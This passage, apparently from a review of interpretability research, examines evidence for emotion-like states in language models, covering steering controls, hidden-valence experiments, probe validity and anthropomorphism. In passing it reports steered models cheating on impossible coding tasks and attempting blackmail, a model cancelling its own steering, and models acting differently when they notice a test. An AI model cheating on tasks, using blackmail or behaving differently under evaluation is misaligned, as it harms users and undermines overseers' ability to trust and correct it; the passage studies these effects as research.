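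The researchers also tested whether the effect depends on these words by recording the scores of 21 characteristic words at the start of each answer and keeping them fixed for the rest of it.

| | Words free to change | Words frozen |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 86.5% refused | 26.0% refused |
| Steering towards low arousal | 90.0% refused | 44.0% refused |

Freezing 21 random words instead had no effect. The researchers conclude that freezing the characteristic words makes both ordinary refusals and the steering effect collapse. They are right about ordinary refusals, but the steering effect grew. Steering raised refusals by 3.5 percentage points when the words were free to change and by 18 points when they were frozen. Part of this growth is probably a ceiling effect, since refusals can't rise much above 86.5%. The frozen scores may also include the effect of steering on the first token.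 The test supports the claim that refusals depend on these words, but not the claim that steering works only by changing them later in the answer.

Lexical mediation probably explains some of what happened in Claude too. The "desperate" vector makes words such as "urgent" more likely, and a character who sounds desperate is more likely to do desperate things. Lexical mediation less naturally explains another result from Sofroniew and colleagues, in which steering towards "desperate" made Claude cheat on impossible programming tasks much more often, even though the text accompanying the cheating showed no clear sign of emotion.

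### Random directions as a control

Pushing activations in any direction can disturb a model, so researchers compare the effect of an emotion vector with the effects of random vectors of the same length. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* reports that refusal rates stayed within 2–3 percentage points of the baseline with random vectors. Xing and colleagues found that random vectors had almost no effect on how models interpreted faces, whereas vectors derived from stories and from images both pushed the answer towards the intended emotion.

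The comparison was less clear in smaller models. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) built a valence direction by subtracting the average vector for four unpleasant emotions from the average for four pleasant ones. They steered two Qwen2.5 models along this direction while the models judged whether a film review or a tweet was positive, and compared the effect with that of steering along 50 random directions. The table shows how far the strongest steering shifted the models' log-probability preference for "positive" over "negative".

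| Model and text | Valence, raw | Valence after clean-up | Median random direction | Strongest random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, reviews | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 3B, reviews | 0.34 | 1.21 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 0.5B, tweets | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 3B, tweets | 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

The raw valence direction always did better than the typical random direction but never beat the strongest of the 50. This is a strict standard, since a direction with no special effect would meet it only about 2% of the time. After the same kind of clean-up as in the Claude study, the valence direction easily beat all 50.

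The likely reason is that a single component, which accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these models' activations on neutral text, dominated the raw direction. In the larger model, the clean-up raised the valence direction's cosine similarity with a direction for positive tweets from 0.17 to 0.66. The raw direction's failure is therefore better evidence of a poor vector than of a model that doesn't represent valence. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their main results held without the clean-up, but other researchers can't assume that theirs will.

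Ablation needs a further control, one that removes as much of the activation as the emotion space does. The eight emotion vectors in Khan and colleagues' study span a seven-dimensional space. Removing that space from the activations lowered accuracy on tweets by more than 9 percentage points in both models, while removing seven random dimensions lowered it by less than 1. But in the smaller model, the random removal also took away less of the activation. That model has 896 numbers per token, so seven random dimensions contain on average 7/896, or 0.8%, of an activation's squared length, while the raw emotion space contained 4.7%.

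Khan and colleagues therefore removed only part of the emotion space, just enough to match the random removal. Accuracy on tweets then fell 2.4 points more than with random removal in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger one. These effects, and similar ones after the clean-up, survived a correction for multiple comparisons, but none of the four effects on film reviews did.

This is modest evidence that the models use something in the emotion space to classify tweets. That something may not be emotion, because the space also contains 57–67% of the direction that separates positive tweets from negative ones. A random direction usually has no meaning, so outperforming one shows only that a vector carries something relevant to the task. A direction for another meaningful concept would be a better control.

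### A likelihood ratio for the circle

One hypothesis about a language model that can discuss emotions is that it has learned what emotion words mean and how people who feel those emotions behave, and uses this to predict text. A second hypothesis is that it also has emotion-like states of its own that govern its choices.

A model of either kind has to represent terror as unpleasant and intense. Suppose the circle has a 95% chance of appearing if the second hypothesis is true and a 90% chance if only the first is. These numbers are invented, but a much larger gap is hard to justify when averaged embeddings already reproduce part of the pattern and a base model reproduces the rest. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If we began at 50%, finding the circle would raise the probability of emotion-like states to about 51%.

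The circle is much better evidence against a third possibility, that the vectors are noise. Hollowell shuffled the human ratings 5,000 times and never got correlations as high as the real ones, so the match is useful as a sanity check.

Some other findings in the Claude study count slightly against emotion-like states. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion helps predict the next words, and they work much the same way for Claude, the user and fictional characters. The researchers also looked for a pattern that tracks a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation, but the best candidate failed on ordinary text. They note that a model could still store such a state in another form and retrieve it through attention.

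### Hidden valence

The experiment that best separates the two hypotheses tests for a state stored in that way. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, told models that they were in one of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and asked them to describe the experience. Each model wrote six descriptions of each zone without steering. The researchers then had the model process the finished text again, adding a valence vector only during the passages about one zone. They turned the steering off before asking which zone the model would like to continue in.

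The words were therefore the same in every condition, and the only difference was in the intermediate results that a model stores for earlier tokens and uses through attention. Positive steering still made models more likely to choose the steered zone, negative steering made them less likely to, and stronger steering had larger effects. The effect was robust in five of the seven models. It reversed when those models were asked which zone to avoid, so steering had not simply made the zone's name more likely. Steering along directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow had smaller effects.

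Lexical mediation can't easily explain this, since steering didn't change the text and wasn't active when the model chose. A model with emotion-like states would probably behave this way, but one that only represented the meanings of emotion words might not.

A follow-up experiment weakens that conclusion. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages to describe visits by a person called Maya. In the three models tested, steering Maya's visits shifted the model's own choice 99–108% as much as steering the model's visits had. When the passages included visits by both Maya and the model, the model also predicted that someone who had never been to either zone would prefer the one with positive steering. The hidden valence therefore seems to work more like a note that the place is bad than like a memory of having felt bad. A model could use such a note if it understood emotions without having any.

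The table adds these two results to the illustrative calculation. The probabilities are again invented, and each is conditional on the findings above it.

| Finding | If the model has emotion-like states | If it only understands emotions | Likelihood ratio | Probability of emotion-like states so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of valence and arousal | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Hidden valence changes choices | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 | 74% |
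| Maya's visits count as much as the model's own | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 55% |

Other people would choose different numbers, but either result about hidden valence should change their estimates much more than the circle does, because both hypotheses predict the circle but make different predictions about whose visits matter.

Berg and Kaiser also compared versions of the OLMo 2 32B model from different stages of training. The valence direction was nearly the same in all of them, but hidden valence hardly affected the base version's choices. The effect emerged mainly while the model was learning from pairs of better and worse answers. A researcher who looked only at the valence direction would have found little difference between a model that acts on hidden valence and one that doesn't. It is less clear what the base version lacks, because openly pleasant or unpleasant descriptions hardly affected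 its choices either. It may not have treated the question as a choice.

In a separate experiment, the final version of OLMo had a tool that could cancel steering, but no information about what the steering did. It cancelled strong negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with 4–5% for positive steering and about 7% for random directions. The model may have been trying to escape an unpleasant state, or it may have been reacting to gloomy text it had written under steering, which it could read in this experiment. Repeating the experiment with the text held fixed would separate these explanations.

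## Proposed standards for psychological claims about models

Researchers who study emotion vectors mostly agree on the results, but they agree less on what evidence would justify saying that a model has an emotion, a belief or any other psychological state. The oldest of several general answers comes from psychologists who wanted to know whether their tests measured anything.

### Construct validity

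Nobody can observe anxiety directly, so psychologists need indirect evidence that a questionnaire measures it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call this the problem of construct validity. It arises whenever no single outcome adequately defines what a test is supposed to measure.

They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. If we only want to predict sweating, that figure is enough. If we claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety, we also have to consider other explanations, such as academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims, values or social class. The correlations near zero are as useful as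 the high ones, because anxiety explains the whole pattern and ambition doesn't.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out a procedure for checking whether a test measures the trait it is meant to measure. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure doesn't agree too closely with measures of other traits. Researchers need several methods because every score reflects the method as well as the trait. In one study, interviews gave only weak evidence of a general attitude to authority, even though people's attitudes to their fathers and their bosses correlated at 0.64. Attitudes to peers correlated just as strongly with both (0.65 and 0.76), and the interview's measure of attitudes to bosses did not agree with a checklist's (−0.10).

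Campbell and Fiske's best-known example of failure is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. They compared three of its subtests with three from a test of general mental alertness. Each set had one subtest on memory, one on comprehension and one on vocabulary, and they treated these as three methods.

| Pairs of subtests | Correlations |
|---|---|
| Both social intelligence, different methods | 0.23, 0.30, 0.31 |
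| One of each, different methods | 0.29 to 0.40 |
| One of each, same method | 0.31, 0.47, 0.48 |
| Both mental alertness, different methods | 0.38, 0.48, 0.58 |

The social intelligence subtests correlate with one another, but they correlate slightly better with tests of something else. These data therefore give no reason to think that social intelligence is a separate ability, though a researcher who checked only whether the subtests agreed might have missed this.

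Many studies that match models to psychological theories test only for agreement. A researcher who finds that an axis in a model correlates with human ratings of arousal has convergent evidence, but still needs to check that the axis doesn't track word frequency or text length equally well. The theory-of-mind localizer failed a discriminant test because removing the units selected for arithmetic damaged theory of mind more than removing the units the localizer had selected.

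*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows how little a probe's accuracy reveals about its validity. Suppose two probes are meant to detect good service in restaurant reviews. Both give 1 point for good service, but the second also gives half a point for good food. With a cutoff of 0.75 points, both probes classify every review correctly, even though the second partly measures food.

| Review | Service only | Service plus half for food |
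|---|---|---|
| Good service, good food | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good service, bad food | 1 | 1 |
| Bad service, good food | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 |

Both probes perfectly separate good service from bad, but only the first measures service alone. The second still separates them because it never scores good service below 1 or bad service above 0.5.

Real probes behave similarly. Klein trained probes on activations from Qwen2.5 7B, using reviews in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Nine probes were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one. Rewriting only the comments about food moved their "service" scores by 54–83% of the usual gap between bad and good service. The most accurate service probes also responded strongly when the comments about service changed, so they would all have passed a convergent test. Probes trained on reviews in which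 the two opinions were unrelated were much less sensitive to food (2–28%). For probes that distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses', changing the person's gender moved the score by 9–42% of the gap between the two professions.

Klein also found that choosing the probe that does best on reviews where the food and service ratings differ partly fixes the problem. This reduced the average influence of food in Qwen from 69% to 54%, or to 34% when the choice included probes designed to ignore food, and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The same approach would suit the appraisal probes, because events that are unpleasant are often also someone else's fault.

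This standard has two difficulties. Researchers can test only the confounders they think of, and a failed test is ambiguous. As Cronbach and Meehl point out, when two tests don't correlate as expected, the fault may lie with either test or with the construct. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that models' directions for "this argument is valid" and "this conclusion is plausible" are closely aligned in the layers where steering along them works, while directions for other concepts are not. The researchers' method may have failed to separate validity from plausibility, or the models may confuse the two, as people often do, in which case the overlap is a discovery about the models.

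### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found areas of its brain where activity predicted the emotional situations. The researchers tested so many locations that some were bound to look significant by chance, and they deliberately didn't correct for this.

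*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a worse form. The researchers took a version of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing, and recorded its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews. They found many patterns that correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove the correlations but not the probe's success, which presumably reflects information about the words that remains in a random network's activations.

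The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the particular sample or random seed, or on uncorrected comparisons.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model badly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch:** the researchers measured one thing and made a claim about another, such as reporting that a probe can read a concept as evidence that the network computes it.

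Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error. For mismatch, the paper recommends comparing the trained network with many random ones. Researchers run the same analysis on B random networks, count how many (k) do at least as well as the trained network, and calculate

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks does as well, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The paper applied this test to three popular kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each.

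| What the probe predicts | Model | Better than the random networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | No layer |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia 160M | The last layers |

The sentiment probes easily beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, so the choice of baseline reverses the conclusion. In the random networks used for the place names, only the layers after the trained word vectors were randomized. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones. Most of what might be taken for the model's map of the world was therefore already in its word vectors.

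This test can be too strict. It measures how much the trained layers add, so information that is easy to read from the words themselves will always score low, even if the model relies on it. The sentiment probes' lead over the random networks also grew in later layers, though it didn't reach significance, so the result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The test is also too lenient in one way, because passing it doesn't rule out the common-source explanation, and the paper calls it a low bar.

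The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems, because more data doesn't help when two explanations fit equally well. It recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. It also recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses.

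### Why the largest pattern may not be the most important

Even in a trained network, and even when the statistics are done correctly, the most visible pattern can be a poor guide to what the network computes. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, an easy one (a linear function of the input) and a hard one (a highly nonlinear function). The network reported both perfectly on new inputs. Yet just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations and the hard one for only about 5%. A chart of the main components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and no visible trace of the hard one.

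The bias also distorts comparisons between systems. A common method, representational similarity analysis, measures how far apart each pair of inputs is in one system and checks whether the same pairs are far apart in another. Suppose a network represents an easy feature and a hard feature, each either 1 or −1, with two numbers, 3 × easy and 1 × hard. A later layer can read both features perfectly from the signs of these numbers. Compare this network with two others, one that represents only the easy feature and one that represents only the hard feature, each at three times its value. The table gives the squared distances between inputs.

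| Inputs differ in | Network with both features | Easy feature only | Hard feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hard feature | 4 | 0 | 36 |
| The easy feature | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Both | 40 | 36 | 36 |

The distances in the first network correlate at 0.99 with those in the easy-only network and at −0.41 with those in the hard-only one. The first network computes both features equally well, but these correlations could lead us to conclude that it ignores the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues found the same effect in trained networks. Some networks that had learned only hard tasks looked more like networks trained on easier tasks than like others trained on the same hard tasks.

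The gap arises partly because networks usually learn easy features first. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Networks can also represent a complicated feature in more ways, so its influence spreads over more dimensions and varies more between networks. Similar biases appeared in transformers, the type of network behind language models, and with different training settings.

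This matters for every match that starts from the main axes of variation, including the emotion circle and the logarithmic number line. Whether a text is pleasant is probably one of the easier things to learn about it, so valence could be the largest axis in both a model's emotion vectors and a brain's, even if the two had little else in common. A smaller signal, such as who is to blame, might have more effect on what the model does next. The experiment shows that researchers need to measure a pattern's importance by something other than its size, and the obvious candidate is to change the pattern and see what happens. It doesn't show that large patterns are unimportant, since the easy feature was real and the model used it.

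### The causal standard

The best argument for requiring interventions is that a claim that a model uses a construct is a claim about cause and effect. Joshi and colleagues organise the requirement around the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder", in which evidence from one rung doesn't justify claims on a higher one. The lowest rung is association, such as whether an activation predicts refusals. The middle is intervention, such as whether changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. The top is the counterfactual, such as whether the model would have refused a particular request if the activation had been different.

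Two iron filings, one of which is magnetised, illustrate the value of interventions. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. What researchers can learn about a model likewise depends on which interventions they use. If sentiment and topic always change together in their data, no analysis of those data can separate a representation of one from a representation of the other.

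A review of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely, so it is better evidence of unclear language than of wrong conclusions. Researchers also often confuse sufficient causes with necessary ones. Patching may show that changing one component is enough to change the output, but changing another component might have had the same effect.

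Hu and colleagues draw on the history of neuroscience for five principles, which they see as a cycle that researchers can enter at any point:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a direction or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does.
4. Find out how the components depend on one another.
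5. Look for what stays the same across tasks, models and training runs, and reconsider the original choice if necessary.

They add that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. The fourth principle is the least familiar in work on language models. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, a motor area in each half of its brain shows activity that predicts the movement. This activity soon recovered when researchers briefly silenced one side, but when they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Each side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it on the other side, which neither experiment would have shown alone.

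For a likeness claim, the third and fourth principles are the hardest to meet. A psychological theory such as CMR describes a sequence of steps, so researchers have to show that the attention heads perform those steps in that order, not just that some heads matter for recall.

### How interventions mislead

Interventions can also produce false positives and false negatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of a false negative. An input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Removing either component leaves the output unchanged because the other still works, so somebody who tested one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Somebody who looked for the smallest circuit that reproduces the output would find two, A alone and B alone, and could not choose between them on simplicity.

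More varied interventions solve this case. If we set B to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, which can't be explained by A alone. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 also makes the output 1, which can't be explained by B alone, so only an explanation that includes both components fits both results. Real networks are harder because nobody knows in advance how many backup routes there are or when they operate.

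False positives can arise when researchers patch a direction instead of a whole activation. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for all ordinary inputs, although the output would change if it weren't. A researcher patches the diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71), from a singular sentence into a plural one:

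(1, 0) becomes (0, −1)

The second number is now −1, so the output changes. The researcher concludes that the model uses this direction to represent whether the subject is plural. But the model normally ignores the first number and never changes the second. The patch changed the output by making the second number depend on the first. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that searches for linear directions can produce related errors in practice. In one test, a grammatical subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The risk grew as the searches became more flexible.

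Steering has a similar weakness. If later layers read only the first number, adding (1, 0), (1, 5) or (1, −20) has the same effect on the output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that infinitely many directions can have equivalent effects in this way. A steering vector's effect therefore can't establish that the vector is the model's own representation of a trait. Steering can also fail to act on concepts independently even when probes distinguish them accurately, as happened with known concepts in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025). The researchers think their methods for finding the steering directions were more likely to be at fault than the probes.

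Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise the most general challenge in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to an algorithm for it if distributed alignment search can use any translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps, instead of only a rotation. This is roughly because a network's activations usually differ for every input. A flexible enough translation can in effect identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap, and output an activation that makes the network give that answer.

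The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but the experiments also included language models with random weights, which can't. The task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names recur. With a flexible translation, swaps had the predicted effect 100% of the time in the random-weight models. Rotations came close to that score only in a fully trained model that could do the task.

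Sutter and colleagues caution that their proof describes an extreme form of overfitting and doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a translation from limited data. This is less reassuring because they scored the swaps on new examples in their own experiments. A better defence is that most researchers use rotations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that represented a causal variable nonlinearly. Restricting the search to simple translations is reasonable if models store variables in simple ways, but the swaps can't test that assumption.

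These problems are worst when researchers train a search to produce the effect they predicted. In the lookback study, the researchers copied a whole activation from one story to another, without training anything, and the model answered "beer" as their account predicted. Neither a flexible translation nor an unused direction could have produced that result. Removing a learned direction is a less reliable check. In the example of singular and plural subjects, removing the diagonal direction turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). The second number is no longer 0, so the output changes even though the model doesn't normally use the diagonal direction.

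### Should behaviour come first?

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think researchers often start searching inside the model too early. Researchers usually list the features of a mental state, such as belief, and then look for an internal representation that has them. Friedman and Duede's best argument is that another state may have the same features. Somebody planning a building project might budget for the highest estimate without believing it will cost that much. Philosophers call this acceptance. Accepted claims also guide action, fit together and apply across subjects, so they could meet much the same conditions Herrmann and Levinstein set for belief.

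We distinguish belief from acceptance by varying the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same when the stakes change, while acceptance depends on the stakes. A probe trained on statements labelled true or false can't reveal this difference, because the stakes don't vary in its training data. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to observe models across many kinds of conversation, with different prompts, tools, instructions and histories, before interpreting the models' internals.

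This idea comes from a 2017 paper in which John Krakauer and other neuroscientists criticised their field for studying circuits at the expense of behaviour. One example is that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. A more telling one is the weakly electric fish, which senses its surroundings with an electric field. Researchers had mapped how these fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that prey produce much narrower signals, and that the broad ones were mainly communication from other fish. When they tested narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

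Behavioural evidence can also correct a hasty interpretation of a model's internals. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it activates candidates for the final word before it writes the line. One philosopher doubted that these candidates are intentions, because a rejected one such as "cat" still influences a line that will end in "hat". Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B in mind and act in ways that leave it open. Whether Claude does something similar depends on how it behaves when its first plan fails.

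Behaviour alone can't support a claim that a model's algorithm is like a human's, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. This is why researchers looked inside models. The network with components A and B gives the same answers as a network with only one of them. Claude's answer of 95 could have come from carrying the 1 or from the two parallel paths that Anthropic traced, and Claude wrongly explained that it had carried the 1. A model may also behave differently when it notices it is being tested, as Friedman and Duede recognise.

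However, a weaker form of their argument survives. They accept that mechanistic work is worth doing and object mainly to doing it in isolation. Researchers could also use internal evidence in the test for acceptance by varying the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed, then checking whether the representation that guides the answer changes. They would use the behavioural distinction to choose which inputs to compare, and an intervention to find what caused the difference. The experiment with the shuffled detective novel worked in much the same way.

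### Human theories as sources of hypotheses

Researchers can still use psychology under these standards. A theory can suggest a good experiment even if it isn't true of the model and, as with reverse inference, choosing a hypothesis requires less evidence than accepting one. The taxonomic and similarity accounts of inference made opposite predictions about penguins and bees, and the experiment was informative even though it didn't decide between them.

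A rough human concept can also lead to a better one, which Cronbach and Meehl call the "bootstraps" effect. Their example is temperature, an idea that began with some things feeling hotter than others. Scientists first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. It then proved more consistent than touch, and the theory of moving molecules explained why it worked, so today we would trust it over our hands.

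Researchers studying a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello first looked for a representation of which squares were black and which were white, and it seemed to be nonlinear. Others then looked for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and found a simple linear representation. Friedman and Duede take the difference as a warning that researchers project their own concepts onto models. The case also shows how such projection can be corrected, since the first concept was close enough to the right one for other researchers to improve on it.

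The objection is that researchers may not look for anything that has no human name. A researcher with a list of emotions will find directions for emotions, but may miss a more important distinction that cuts across all of them. Joshi and colleagues suggest that describing models may require new words. Hu and colleagues recommend working in the other direction too, using mechanisms found in models as hypotheses about people or the wider world, as long as researchers then test them against independent evidence.

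### Seeing too much and too little

People tend to see minds where there are none. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review several explanations. One is that our ancestors did better by being overcautious. If missing a predator is 1,000 times as harmful as mistaking a bush for one, it is better to run whenever the chance of a predator is above about 0.1%, so nearly all the alarms will be false. People who watch triangles and circles move around a screen readily describe a chase or a quarrel. In the 1960s, users attributed understanding to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot.

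Language models are especially easy to anthropomorphize because, until recently, only people could hold a varied conversation. Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Experts do it too, and their choice of verbs can assume a conclusion that nobody has tested. For example, a researcher who finds a vector that responds to descriptions of threats and writes that the model "feels" threatened has claimed more than the finding shows.

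The opposite error, which gets less attention, is to dismiss every psychological claim on the grounds that a language model only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein answered this objection in the case of belief. Refusing to use psychological concepts can hide useful facts. Researchers who would not look for anything like desperation in Claude would have had little reason to test the vector that made it more likely to attempt blackmail. If a future model can suffer, people who assume that it can't may treat it badly.

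Freire and colleagues recommend judging each capacity separately. Evidence that a model can plan isn't evidence that it can feel, and psychologists have found that people judge these two kinds of capacity separately in other beings too. Overestimating a model's memory may lead somebody to rely on it for the wrong task, but underestimating its capacity to suffer, if it has one, could do much more harm. So it is reasonable to take precautions for a model's welfare on weaker evidence than we would need to conclude that it has feelings.
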